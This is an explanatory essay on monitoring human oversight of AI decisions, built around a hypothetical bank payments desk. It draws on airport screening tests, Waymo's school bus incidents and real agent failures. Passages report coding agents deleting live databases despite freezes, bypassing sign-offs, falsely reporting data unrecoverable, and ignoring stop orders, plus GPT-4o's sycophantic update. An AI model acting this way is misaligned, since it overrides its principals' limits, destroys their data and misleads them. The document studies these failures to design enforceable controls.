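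The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so it does not show how many safe ones the automated check would have blocked. The people it tested were also approving a long series of requests. A person who looked only at the few cases that were difficult for the check might do much better.

Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the X-rays. Because radiologists combined the evidence badly, the best arrangement gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction, and few to a radiologist who did. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to them with the AI's help.

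This suggests dividing the payments desk's work according to who has useful information. The analyst should get the payments where a phone call could reveal something that the agent cannot look up. The bank could also hide the agent's recommendation on some of these payments until she has made the call.

### Measures against one error that increase the other

Most remedies aim at one of the two errors, and a bank that adopts one should check what happens to the other.

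| Measure | Error it should reduce | How it may increase the other error |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst decides before she sees the recommendation | Accepting a wrong answer | She defends her first answer against a better one |
| The bank shows her the agent's past mistakes | Accepting a wrong answer | She rejects an agent that is still more accurate than she is |
| She can adjust the agent's output | Overruling a right answer | Her adjustments make a good output worse |
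| A supervisor must approve overrides | Overruling a right answer | She lets wrong outputs stand to avoid the extra work |

The first measure is a type of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can rely on the machine. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance. The measure would also take the analyst time on every case. The last measure did not stop staff in Allegheny County from rejecting wrong scores, but those staff had strong evidence of their own.

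Better information is more likely to reduce both errors. If the analyst phones the customer, she is more likely to release a genuine payment the agent wanted to block, and to block a fraud she would otherwise have released. A record of which kinds of payment the agent gets wrong would also help her decide when to overrule it, but a general warning that it makes mistakes would not.

### A release decision at OpenAI

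When companies decide whether to release a model, they can accept a wrong answer and overrule a right one at the same time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept the model from being sycophantic, or trying too hard to please.

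OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good before the release, and a small user trial suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers, however, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically mention sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company chose the favourable measurements over the testers' vague doubt and released the update.

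The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The model flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell something was wrong and changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had accepted a wrong answer from its measurements and overruled its testers, who were right. The training had rewarded the model for pleasing users, and the trial then measured whether it pleased them, so the favourable results were not independent evidence that the model was safe. The trial results matched the training signal partly because both depended on users' approval, just as the agent and the analyst had both relied on the account's age.

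One bad release does not prove that testers' doubts should always decide the outcome, because OpenAI does not report in its account how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. The company has since committed to blocking releases over such doubts even when the user trial looks good, which will probably also delay some harmless updates. A less drastic response is to investigate the doubts before deciding. If OpenAI had asked the testers for the conversations that felt wrong and compared the old and new models on similar ones, it might have discovered the sycophancy before its users did.

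## What has to be monitored in human decisions

The payments desk's analyst overrules the agent in 27 of the 60 cases it escalates each day. Suppose that a year later she overrules it in only three. That 5% override rate doesn't show how many of the agent's errors she is catching. She may be catching all of them if the agent now makes only three wrong recommendations a day, but she is missing at least 23 if it still makes 26.

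In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on credit scores that the German company SCHUFA supplied to banks. According to Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, bank employees never contested the scores, so the court did not regard their involvement as meaningful. But a rate of zero does not show how many scores the employees should have contested. To find out, a bank needs cases for which it already knows the right answer.

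### Seeded cases

Airports have long tested security officers with seeded cases, because real bombs and guns are too rare to measure how well officers find them. Threat image projection adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a test. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again without the added image. The system records each test as a hit or a miss.

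Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many tests it takes to measure one officer. Their yardstick was reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that comes from real differences between them and not from chance. It grows with the number of tests according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

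new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the present reliability and k is the new test length divided by the old. Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to 0.82.

On average, an officer had to take 125 tests for their score to have a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. The tests also had to be hard enough. As the average hit rate rose to about 90%, the officers' scores moved closer together, and the number of tests needed for 0.7 roughly doubled, from 93 to 189. The hit rate may have risen because the officers became more skilled or because they learned to recognise the images.

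The airport also sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items. Officers who did better on the projected images were more likely to find the real items. A hit rate one standard deviation higher on the images was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real one. But officers found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected images. Seeded cases are therefore better for comparing people, or tracking one person over time, than for estimating what share of real errors someone will catch.

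The payments desk could test the analyst with old payments whose outcome it knows. It would change the names and dates and put the agent's files on these payments in the analyst's queue, some with a wrong recommendation and others with a right one. The bank has to make sure these payments move no real money, and if the analyst phones the customer, a colleague has to answer. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists a similar option called "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

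### Skill and willingness to reject

Suppose a new analyst joins the desk and receives 200 seeded cases over 50 working days. The agent's recommendation is wrong in 50 of them and right in 150. She rejects 30 of the wrong recommendations and 15 of the right ones. H, the share of wrong recommendations she rejects, is therefore 0.60, and F, the share of right recommendations she rejects, is 0.10.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed signal detection theory as a framework for such work. The theory separates two things that an override rate mixes together. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the analyst distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of a problem she needs before she rejects an output. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

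d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 0.5 gives 0, a share of 0.60 gives about 0.25, and a share of 0.10 gives about −1.28. For the new analyst:

d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.5

c = −½[0.25 + (−1.28)] ≈ 0.5

If d′ were zero, she would reject right and wrong outputs equally often. A positive c means she is reluctant to reject, and a negative c means she rejects readily. Two other invented analysts, tested on the same 200 cases, show why the bank needs both numbers.

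| Analyst | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New analyst | 30 of 50 | 15 of 150 | 22.5% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Guesser | 11 of 50 | 34 of 150 | 22.5% | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Sceptic | 43 of 50 | 49 of 150 | 46% | 1.5 | −0.3 |

The guesser overrules the agent exactly as often as the new analyst does, but cannot tell the agent's right answers from its wrong ones. The sceptic overrules the agent twice as often as the new analyst does, and is no better than the new analyst at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training or better information might help the guesser. The sceptic may only need to know what each kind of error costs the bank.

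The same split can help a bank decide how to present a case. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, makes two competing predictions about long records of an agent's steps. A long record might be convincing enough to make errors harder to catch, which would lower d′. Or it might give the overseer more reasons for doubt, which would lower c and lead to more rejections of both right and wrong answers. The desk could test this on its analysts by attaching long files to half of the seeded cases and short files to the rest.

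The formulas assume that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong outputs. If the spreads differ, a shift in the analyst's threshold alone can change d′. The bank also has to adjust the counts slightly for anyone who catches every wrong output, because z(1) is infinite.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose the bank installs a better agent that gets 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, and the new analyst reviews every case. She corrects 30 of the errors, but she also overrules 10% of the agent's 950 right answers, which adds 95 errors. The total rises from 50 to 115.

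Review breaks even when the errors it removes equal the errors it adds. If e is the agent's error rate, this happens when eH = (1 − e)F, which gives:

e = F / (H + F) = 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 14%

With only 200 seeded cases, the true break-even rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 22%. The better agent's 5% error rate is below that range, so the conclusion holds. But on the desk's present escalations, the agent is wrong in 26 of 60 cases (43%), so the same analyst would remove far more errors than she added.

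Telling her to overrule the better agent less often would help only a little. With a d′ of 1.5, and using the threshold that minimises total errors, she would correct about six of the 50 errors and add three or four new ones. To help much more, she needs better information or a queue limited to cases where the agent is more likely to be wrong.

The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one always produces the right one. It ignores the cost of her time. It also treats both errors as equally costly, which is rarely true. If an uncorrected error costs M and overruling a right answer costs A, the break-even rate becomes:

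e = FA / (HM + FA)

If an uncorrected error costs ten times as much as a needless override, the break-even rate falls to 1.6%, and reviewing the better agent becomes worthwhile. The bank must therefore agree on these costs before it uses the formula to decide whether to remove a reviewer.

A further assumption is that H and F stay the same when errors become rarer, but psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had students look for rare letters among similar ones and mixed in extra test cases that always contained a target. In one experiment, the extra cases raised detection of the real targets from 68% to 76% without significantly increasing false alarms. In another, they did not improve detection of a target that never appeared in the extra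 cases.

Fraud files are very different from letters on a screen, so the effect may not be the same size. Still, seeded cases might keep the analyst alert as well as measure her performance, if they include every kind of fraud the bank wants her to find. The experiments also suggest that a test in which a quarter of the recommendations are wrong may overstate the share of errors she would catch when only 5% are wrong. At 5%, she might also reject fewer correct recommendations, so the bank cannot know in advance whether the break-even rate would rise or fall. The bank should seed wrong recommendations at close to their real rate, even though collecting enough of them will take longer.

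### Signals from ordinary work

Seeded cases accumulate slowly, so it would help if the bank could judge attention from everyday behaviour. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 36 people who used a coding agent to write short programs. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects.

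Participants' confidence ratings were almost useless for detecting missed defects. In 34 of the 43 cases in which participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Typing speed, cursor movement and heart measurements did not separate successes from failures either. Participants who fixed the defect spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43% for those who missed it), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

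Time spent was a better signal. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect, so the gap exaggerates how much longer careful checking takes. At the payments desk, blocking a payment takes no longer than releasing it, so the bank would have to make its own measurements of how time spent relates to catching errors.

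Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. For example, the bank could measure the share of large payments for which the analyst phones the customer. A change in any of these signals could have an innocent explanation, so the bank should respond by looking more closely, for instance with more seeded cases.

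| Signal | Change worth investigating | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | It falls while the files get longer | The analyst has more experience, or the files are clearer |
| Requests for information | She phones fewer customers about large payments | The agent's files now answer her questions |
| Reasons given | She repeats one phrase for most overrides | The cases really are alike |
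| Agreement between reviewers | Two analysts disagree more often about the same payments | The payments have become harder to judge |
| Workload | She misses more seeded errors when the queue is long | Harder cases arrive at busy times |
| Outcomes of overridden cases | More payments she released against advice prove fraudulent | Fraud has become more common |
| Practice without AI | She scores worse without the agent's file than six months ago | The practice cases were harder |

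*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who must file a report after every override may let an output stand because they doubt they could justify rejecting it. The bank can reduce this pressure by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the analyst agreed with the agent.

Agreement between reviewers is ambiguous because two analysts who both follow the agent will nearly always agree. The bank can learn more by hiding the agent's recommendation from one of them. If analysts who see a recommendation to block a payment block it 80% of the time, and analysts who don't see it block 60% of the same payments, the recommendation is changing one decision in five. Seeded cases can then show whether those changes are improvements.

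Airports again have the most experience with workload. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which officers under a high workload began to miss more projected threats after ten minutes. EU rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over time. Analysts' work is more varied than screening, so the bank should set its own limit by comparing their results on seeded cases with the time since their last break.

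The outcomes of overridden cases are the most direct evidence, but the bank may never learn whether a payment the analyst blocked was fraudulent, whereas it eventually learns about many of the frauds she released. Having her practise without the agent's file avoids this problem if the bank uses old payments with known outcomes, and it can then score her decisions the same day.

### The conditions for effective oversight

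The bank can tell from a low d′ that a reviewer is not catching errors, but not why. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if it meets four conditions, each of which the desk can check.

| Condition | What it requires | Check at the payments desk |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a real difference to the outcome | Have her block a test payment and confirm that it stops; count how many of her overrides managers reverse |
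| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation, the risk and what she can do about it | Add missing evidence to some seeded files and see whether d′ rises |
| Self-control | She can keep her attention on the task, choose an action and carry it out | Compare seeded results by time of day and length of queue |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to everyone affected | Review targets, bonuses and discipline; see whether decisions shift when these change |

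A technical test of whether people can change the system's decisions is not enough, because their managers may discourage them from doing so. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers had the authority to change its choice. But *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. A bank should therefore survey its analysts anonymously about what happens to people who overrule the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding a decision should not harm someone's career when the employer also measures how many cases people finish.

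A lack of power may also affect the other conditions. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those with one. The experiment measured how knowledgeable they felt, not what they knew, but people who think they cannot change the result have less reason to study the case.

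Intentions are the hardest condition to measure, and they depend heavily on the employer. According to EDPS, Robodebt staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but many passed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Some other accounts say the notices went out without human oversight. EDPS also describes a study in which 1,400 professionals used AI recommendations in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness. A bank that wants its analysts to protect customers has to set targets that don't conflict with that goal.

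Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" open, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. A bank could therefore convince itself that an analyst meets all four conditions even though her reviews add more errors than they remove. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The desk can apply that standard by using H, F and the outcomes to detect a problem, and then use the four conditions to look for the cause.

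### Surveillance, gaming and blame

Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend much of this monitoring, acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could later use the data to judge performance. Some airports already reward or penalise officers for their scores on projected threats, and EU rules require extra training for officers who score below a threshold.

Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. In the last six months of their airport study, no officer had taken enough tests to reach 0.9. At one wrong seeded case a day, the payments desk would need about two years to reach the airport's average of 481 tests, and the analyst might have changed by then. The bank should therefore use the results mainly for the whole team and for training. It also has little reason to record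 gaze or heart rate, since neither reliably identified inattentive reviewers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

Staff can also game the tests. An analyst whose bonus depends only on catching wrong outputs can achieve a perfect H by rejecting every output, so the bank has to measure F as well. The airport system in Buser's study could not measure F, because it recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and officers reject many bags for reasons such as oversized liquids. If the bank rewards longer reviews, an analyst can leave a file open while she does something else.

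People may also recognise the tests. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that officers thought about a third of the projected images they rated had visible flaws or looked unrealistic. The payments desk can check for this by comparing how long analysts spend on seeded cases and on similar real ones. It should retire seeded cases after use and occasionally have a colleague send a test payment through the whole desk, as airports do with their covert tests. It can tell analysts that tests exist without revealing which cases they are. The airport's officers knew they were being tested, and their results still predicted who would find real items.

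The most serious objection is that monitoring encourages managers to blame reviewers for a design they cannot change. Chiodo and colleagues use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash, while the faulty system stays in use. Managers could easily use a list of the analyst's missed errors to blame her in this way. Sterz and colleagues argue that she is morally responsible for preventing a loss only if she had the power, knowledge and self-control to do so.

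This is a strong argument against using the results to punish people, but a weaker one against collecting them. Without seeded cases, the bank could learn only from real losses, which are easiest to blame on the person who approved the payment. Seeded cases also let the bank compare how different people handle the same file. In the coding experiment, success ranged from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, but it varied even more between tasks, from 8% to 75%.

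If one analyst misses cases that her colleagues catch, she may need training or a lighter queue. But if nine out of ten analysts approve the same fraudulent payment because the agent's file does not mention that its search of the receiving account failed, training them will not help, and the bank has to change what the agent gives them.

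## Failures at the hand-offs

Rules, agents and people pass information to one another, and different information can be lost in each direction. For example, if nine out of ten analysts approve the same fraud because the agent's file omits a failed search, the failure is in the hand-off from agent to analyst.

| Hand-off | What passes | What can get lost | How the loss shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to person | A question or a case | What the agent saw, doubted or failed to check | The answer contradicts evidence the agent already had |
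| Rule to agent | A limit | The limit's force, if the agent can read it but still act against it | The agent takes a forbidden action |
| Agent to rule | A score | What the number means | Nothing shows until losses appear weeks later |
| Person to agent | An order to wait or stop | The order itself, or its priority | The log contains actions after the order |
| Person to rule | A correction | The pattern across many cases | People keep correcting the same mistake |

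A rule can also pass a case straight to a person, as the hospital alerts did.

### Agent to person: the school bus in Austin

The best-documented case involves a driverless taxi in Austin, Texas. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is still investigating it, and the facts below come from its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account that may change.

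At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has no central divider, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

An empty car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was coming the other way and stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker, who can advise the company's cars but does not drive them: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

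The law was the fixed rule in this system, and nobody at Waymo had the authority to waive it. The car's software had to decide whether the rule applied, and it stopped as if it did. The remote worker only had to answer a factual question, but the car moved off after the wrong answer, so the error had the same effect as permission to break the law.

The question also had two parts, so "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. NTSB does not report which the worker meant. Separate questions would have made a mistake easier to spot, because a worker who said the vehicle was a school bus would then have had to check its lights and stop arms.

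Waymo says its cars do not depend on such answers. In a February 2026 letter published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, the company wrote that its software can reject a remote worker's suggestion and is designed to refuse unsafe paths. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the same office, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on such assurances. The case does cast doubt on them, although the safeguard may have worked as designed. A check for unsafe paths looks for things the car might hit, and the lane past the bus may have been clear. The check would not necessarily detect that using the lane was illegal.

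How much the answer should have counted depends on what the car's software had already detected. Suppose it was 95% sure that the signals were on, which is odds of 19 to 1. Suppose also that remote workers answer this question correctly 98% of the time, whether the signals are on or off. After a "No", the odds that the signals are on become:

19 × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.39

That is still a 28% chance, which is far too high for driving past children. If the software's initial estimate had been only 50%, the same answer would have reduced the chance to 2%. Software that discards its own estimate when an answer arrives treats both cases the same way. Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published the software's estimate.

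An independent check could have used the car's own cameras to look for flashing lights and an extended stop arm. Alternatively, a second remote worker could have answered without seeing the first answer. The simplest safeguard would let a worker's answer keep the car waiting but not release it while its cameras still detected a stop arm. The car would sometimes wait unnecessarily, but a bus normally withdraws its stop arms once the pupils are on board.

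Several important facts are not yet established:

- **What the worker saw.** NTSB has not reported whether the worker had live video, a still image or a view that other cars blocked.
- **Why the car asked.** The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the question, but NTSB's account gives only the order of events. Waymo says its cars sometimes ask even when they could confidently proceed.
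- **Whether the connection or the worker's qualifications contributed.** Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the worker outdated information, and whether the worker held a US driving licence. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres, which is too short to explain the error, but a frozen image could.
- **The probable cause.** NTSB has not determined it. Safety researcher Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

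The car had stopped, so a worker who deferred to its behaviour would have answered "Yes". Automation bias, the usual explanation when a person makes a mistake while working with a machine, therefore does not obviously explain this one. Time pressure is another possible explanation, because Waymo assesses its remote workers on handling time as well as correctness.

### The recall and the federal query

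The Austin case came two months after Waymo finished installing a fix for a related fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus and then moved off too early. Waymo's software includes a feature that keeps cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then wrongly calculated that they were in the school bus's way and drove on to clear its path.

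Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying stopped. But Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Waymo refused the district's request to suspend service around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Some of the five cars may not yet have had the complete update, but that cannot explain the January case or the incident on 25 March 2026 reported in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

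In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

That reply is encouraging but incomplete. A violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and issues a penalty, and the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that NHTSA also wants to know what caused the later incidents. The fix may have removed the fault that Waymo described in its recall report and still left cars passing buses for another reason, such as a remote worker's wrong answer.

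### When no answer comes

A hand-off to a person can also fail because the person is too busy. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker and wait for it before proceeding. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that these requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

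Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The company notes that ordinary traffic and other drivers caused some of these stops, so the figure overstates the effect of the slow replies.

Such delays can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at a time. If each needed 30 seconds per request, they could answer 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, the cars would rarely wait long. At 200 requests a minute, the backlog would grow by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, a new request would have 600 others ahead of it and would wait more than four minutes.

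Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. The second change is more useful because it reduces the workload, while the alert only warns that the workload is too high.

The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. A car should wait for a school bus, but one that waits at a dark junction may block an ambulance. At the payments desk, a payment should stay on hold while its escalation is unanswered. The escalation should go to a second analyst after a set time, because delay can make a genuine payment arrive too late.

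The desk's agent should therefore pass the following fields with every case:

- one question at a time, with the consequence of each possible answer
- every check the agent made, marked as completed, failed or not attempted
- the original evidence, with the time of each item
- the agent's own conclusion and how sure it was
- the deadline, and what happens if nobody replies

The software should reject a file with an empty field, and the analyst's screen should confirm that the file has opened. When her answer contradicts strong evidence in the file, the software should prompt her for the reason or send the case to a colleague before any money moves. Contradictions should be rare enough that this takes little time, but the bank should count them, because if the check appears on every case, analysts will soon click through it without thinking.

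### Rule to agent: a written freeze and a two-person sign-off

A bank can write "do not change the database" in the agent's instructions, or make it a hard limit by setting the database to refuse changes from the agent. Both kinds of rule have failed, for different reasons.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database during an explicit freeze on changes. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, reports that the founder had written his main restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day of the project, the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives and created about 4,000 fake user records. It also falsely told him that the deleted data could not be recovered.

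Wang and colleagues record that the agent later described its action as a deletion "without permission during an active code and action freeze". The agent had evidently received the rule, so its acknowledgement would not have been a sufficient check, and nothing in the database enforced the rule.

Amazon enforced a two-person sign-off, but its coding agent Kiro bypassed it with an engineer's access before the outage of December 2025. The system checked the account's permissions but not whether two people had made the decision. Wang and colleagues add that the outage was at least the second such disruption within months, and that Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

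| | Replit | Amazon's Kiro |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | No changes during the freeze | Two people approve changes to live systems |
| How it reached the agent | As an instruction | As a restriction on accounts |
| Why it failed | The agent could still change the database | The agent used an account that could bypass the restriction |
| What would have stopped the deletion | Removing the agent's power to change the database | A separate account for the agent, with no power to approve or bypass |

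Both accounts come from press reports rather than the companies' own technical investigations, so details such as the exact commands and permissions remain uncertain, but the difference between the two failures does not depend on them.

Huang argues more broadly that people authorise a task, software approves individual operations, and the harm comes from the combined outcome, so a record could contain 47 approvals without showing what they would lead to. This describes some failures well, but it is less convincing for Replit, where a database that refused every change would have prevented the deletion however many steps the agent took. A company should make sure that its simple prohibitions work before designing a way to judge whole outcomes.

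Permissions can also be broader than their names suggest. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent with an access token (a digital key) that was issued for managing internet domains but could also delete live data. The agent used the token to erase a company's database, and every backup stored with it, in about nine seconds.

Suppose the payments desk requires two people to approve any release above £5,000. The agent needs its own account, which the software never counts as a person. The bank should then log in as the agent on a copy of the system and try to break each rule. It should repeat the test whenever anyone changes an account, because someone could give the agent a manager's access without changing the written rule. Each rule also needs a named owner who approves any exception and sets its end date.

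### Agent to rule: a score just under the threshold

Suppose the desk's agent gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 1, and a fixed rule sends payments that score 0.75 or more to the analyst. One payment scores 0.72, so the software releases it. Three weeks later, it turns out to be fraudulent. Solozobov (2026) uses these numbers in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* to show how hard it is to locate the fault. The score may have been too low, the threshold may have been too high for that type of payment, or each may have been reasonable on its own but not in combination.

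In many companies, data scientists own the model that produces the score, while a business or compliance team owns the threshold. The two teams' software often keeps separate logs, in different formats and for different lengths of time. Each team can test its own part thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

For example, suppose an update to the agent multiplies every score by 0.92.

| | Before the update | After the update |
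|---|---|---|
| Score of the fraudulent payment | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Threshold | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| What happens | The analyst reviews it | The software releases it |
| Data scientists' test: do frauds score higher than genuine payments? | Same result | Same result |
| Compliance team's test: does the rule catch every score of 0.75 or more? | Yes | Yes |

The data scientists see no change because measures such as AUROC depend only on the order of the scores, and multiplying every score by the same number keeps that order. The compliance team finds that the rule works as written. But every payment that used to score between 0.75 and about 0.815 now passes without review. The bank would have had to lower the threshold to 0.69 to keep reviewing the same payments.

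A chart of the rule's firing rate would show a drop if the change affected enough payments. But the compliance team might mistake the drop for a fall in fraud, especially if nobody had told them about the update.

Waymo's recall followed the same pattern. The feature that kept cars out of the way of priority vehicles had existed before August 2025 without causing this behaviour, which began when engineers changed the predictions the feature relied on.

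Wrong inputs are harder to detect. Solozobov gives the example of a payment whose risk score should be 0.85 but is 0.62 because some of the customer's data is out of date. The log records the data the model received, so the case looks like any other low-risk payment. Such a miss leaves no further record, unlike a false alarm, which at least leads to a review that somebody can question.

The score should therefore come with the version of the agent that produced it, the time each input was last updated, the threshold, and the reason for choosing it. The bank can store each threshold with the agent version it was set for, and have the software block any other combination until someone has tested it. One named person should be responsible for the combination and have the authority to hold back a change by either team.

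That test would not detect out-of-date inputs, so the bank also needs to review some payments that score just below the threshold. If 5% of payments scoring between 0.65 and 0.75 were fraudulent, a random sample of 20 a day would contain one fraudulent payment on average. The bank would find out about the missed fraud within days, whereas it might take weeks to find out from customers' complaints.

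### Person to agent: stop commands that did not work

A Meta researcher who worked on AI alignment connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email to help sort it. According to Huang, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. It continued despite repeated stop commands from her phone, and she had to get to her computer to end the program. Wang and colleagues report that by then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

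In this case, a person's instruction to wait disappeared before the agent acted, and the same person's later commands to stop had no effect. Neither account establishes why the stop commands failed. They may have entered the same stream of messages as ordinary requests, which the agent did not process until it had finished what it was doing. Ending the program worked because it did not require the agent to read or obey anything.

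Wang and colleagues describe another incident in which an Australian telecommunications company's agent kept sending technicians to faults by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Halting the agent would not have recalled the technicians already on the road. A stop function therefore has to deal with actions the agent has already started or queued.

The harm an agent does after a stop order depends on how fast it works and how soon the order takes effect. Suppose the desk's agent is clearing a backlog and releases one payment every four seconds. If the order takes 30 seconds to arrive and the agent spends another 30 finishing its current batch, 15 more payments will leave the bank. A human stop order could not have saved the database that an agent erased in nine seconds. For actions that fast, the bank has to prevent the action or delay its effect, for instance by holding every payment for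 two minutes so that a stop order can cancel it.

An order can also go out of date after it arrives correctly. In November 2026 Waymo announced a recall after one of its cars followed a police officer's directions, the officer was temporarily obstructed, and a collision occurred, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company has given few details. A signal to go is safe only while the person who gave it can still see the situation and withdraw it. At the payments desk, an analyst's permission to release a payment should lapse if the payee's details change before the money leaves.

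The desk's stop button should remove the agent's access to the payment system, and the payment system should confirm the removal. The agent's reply that it has stopped is not enough, since the Cincinnati laboratory's agent acknowledged its order to stand down and later installed the software anyway. The bank should test the button every month, during a busy period, from every device that staff are supposed to use. Each test should record how long the agent kept acting after the order and how many actions it took in that time.

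The bank also has to decide in advance what happens to the payments in the agent's queue when the manager stops it. Releasing them all is dangerous because some may be fraudulent. But if stopping the agent leaves 300 genuine payments on hold overnight, the manager may hesitate to do it, so a colleague has to be available to work through the held payments.

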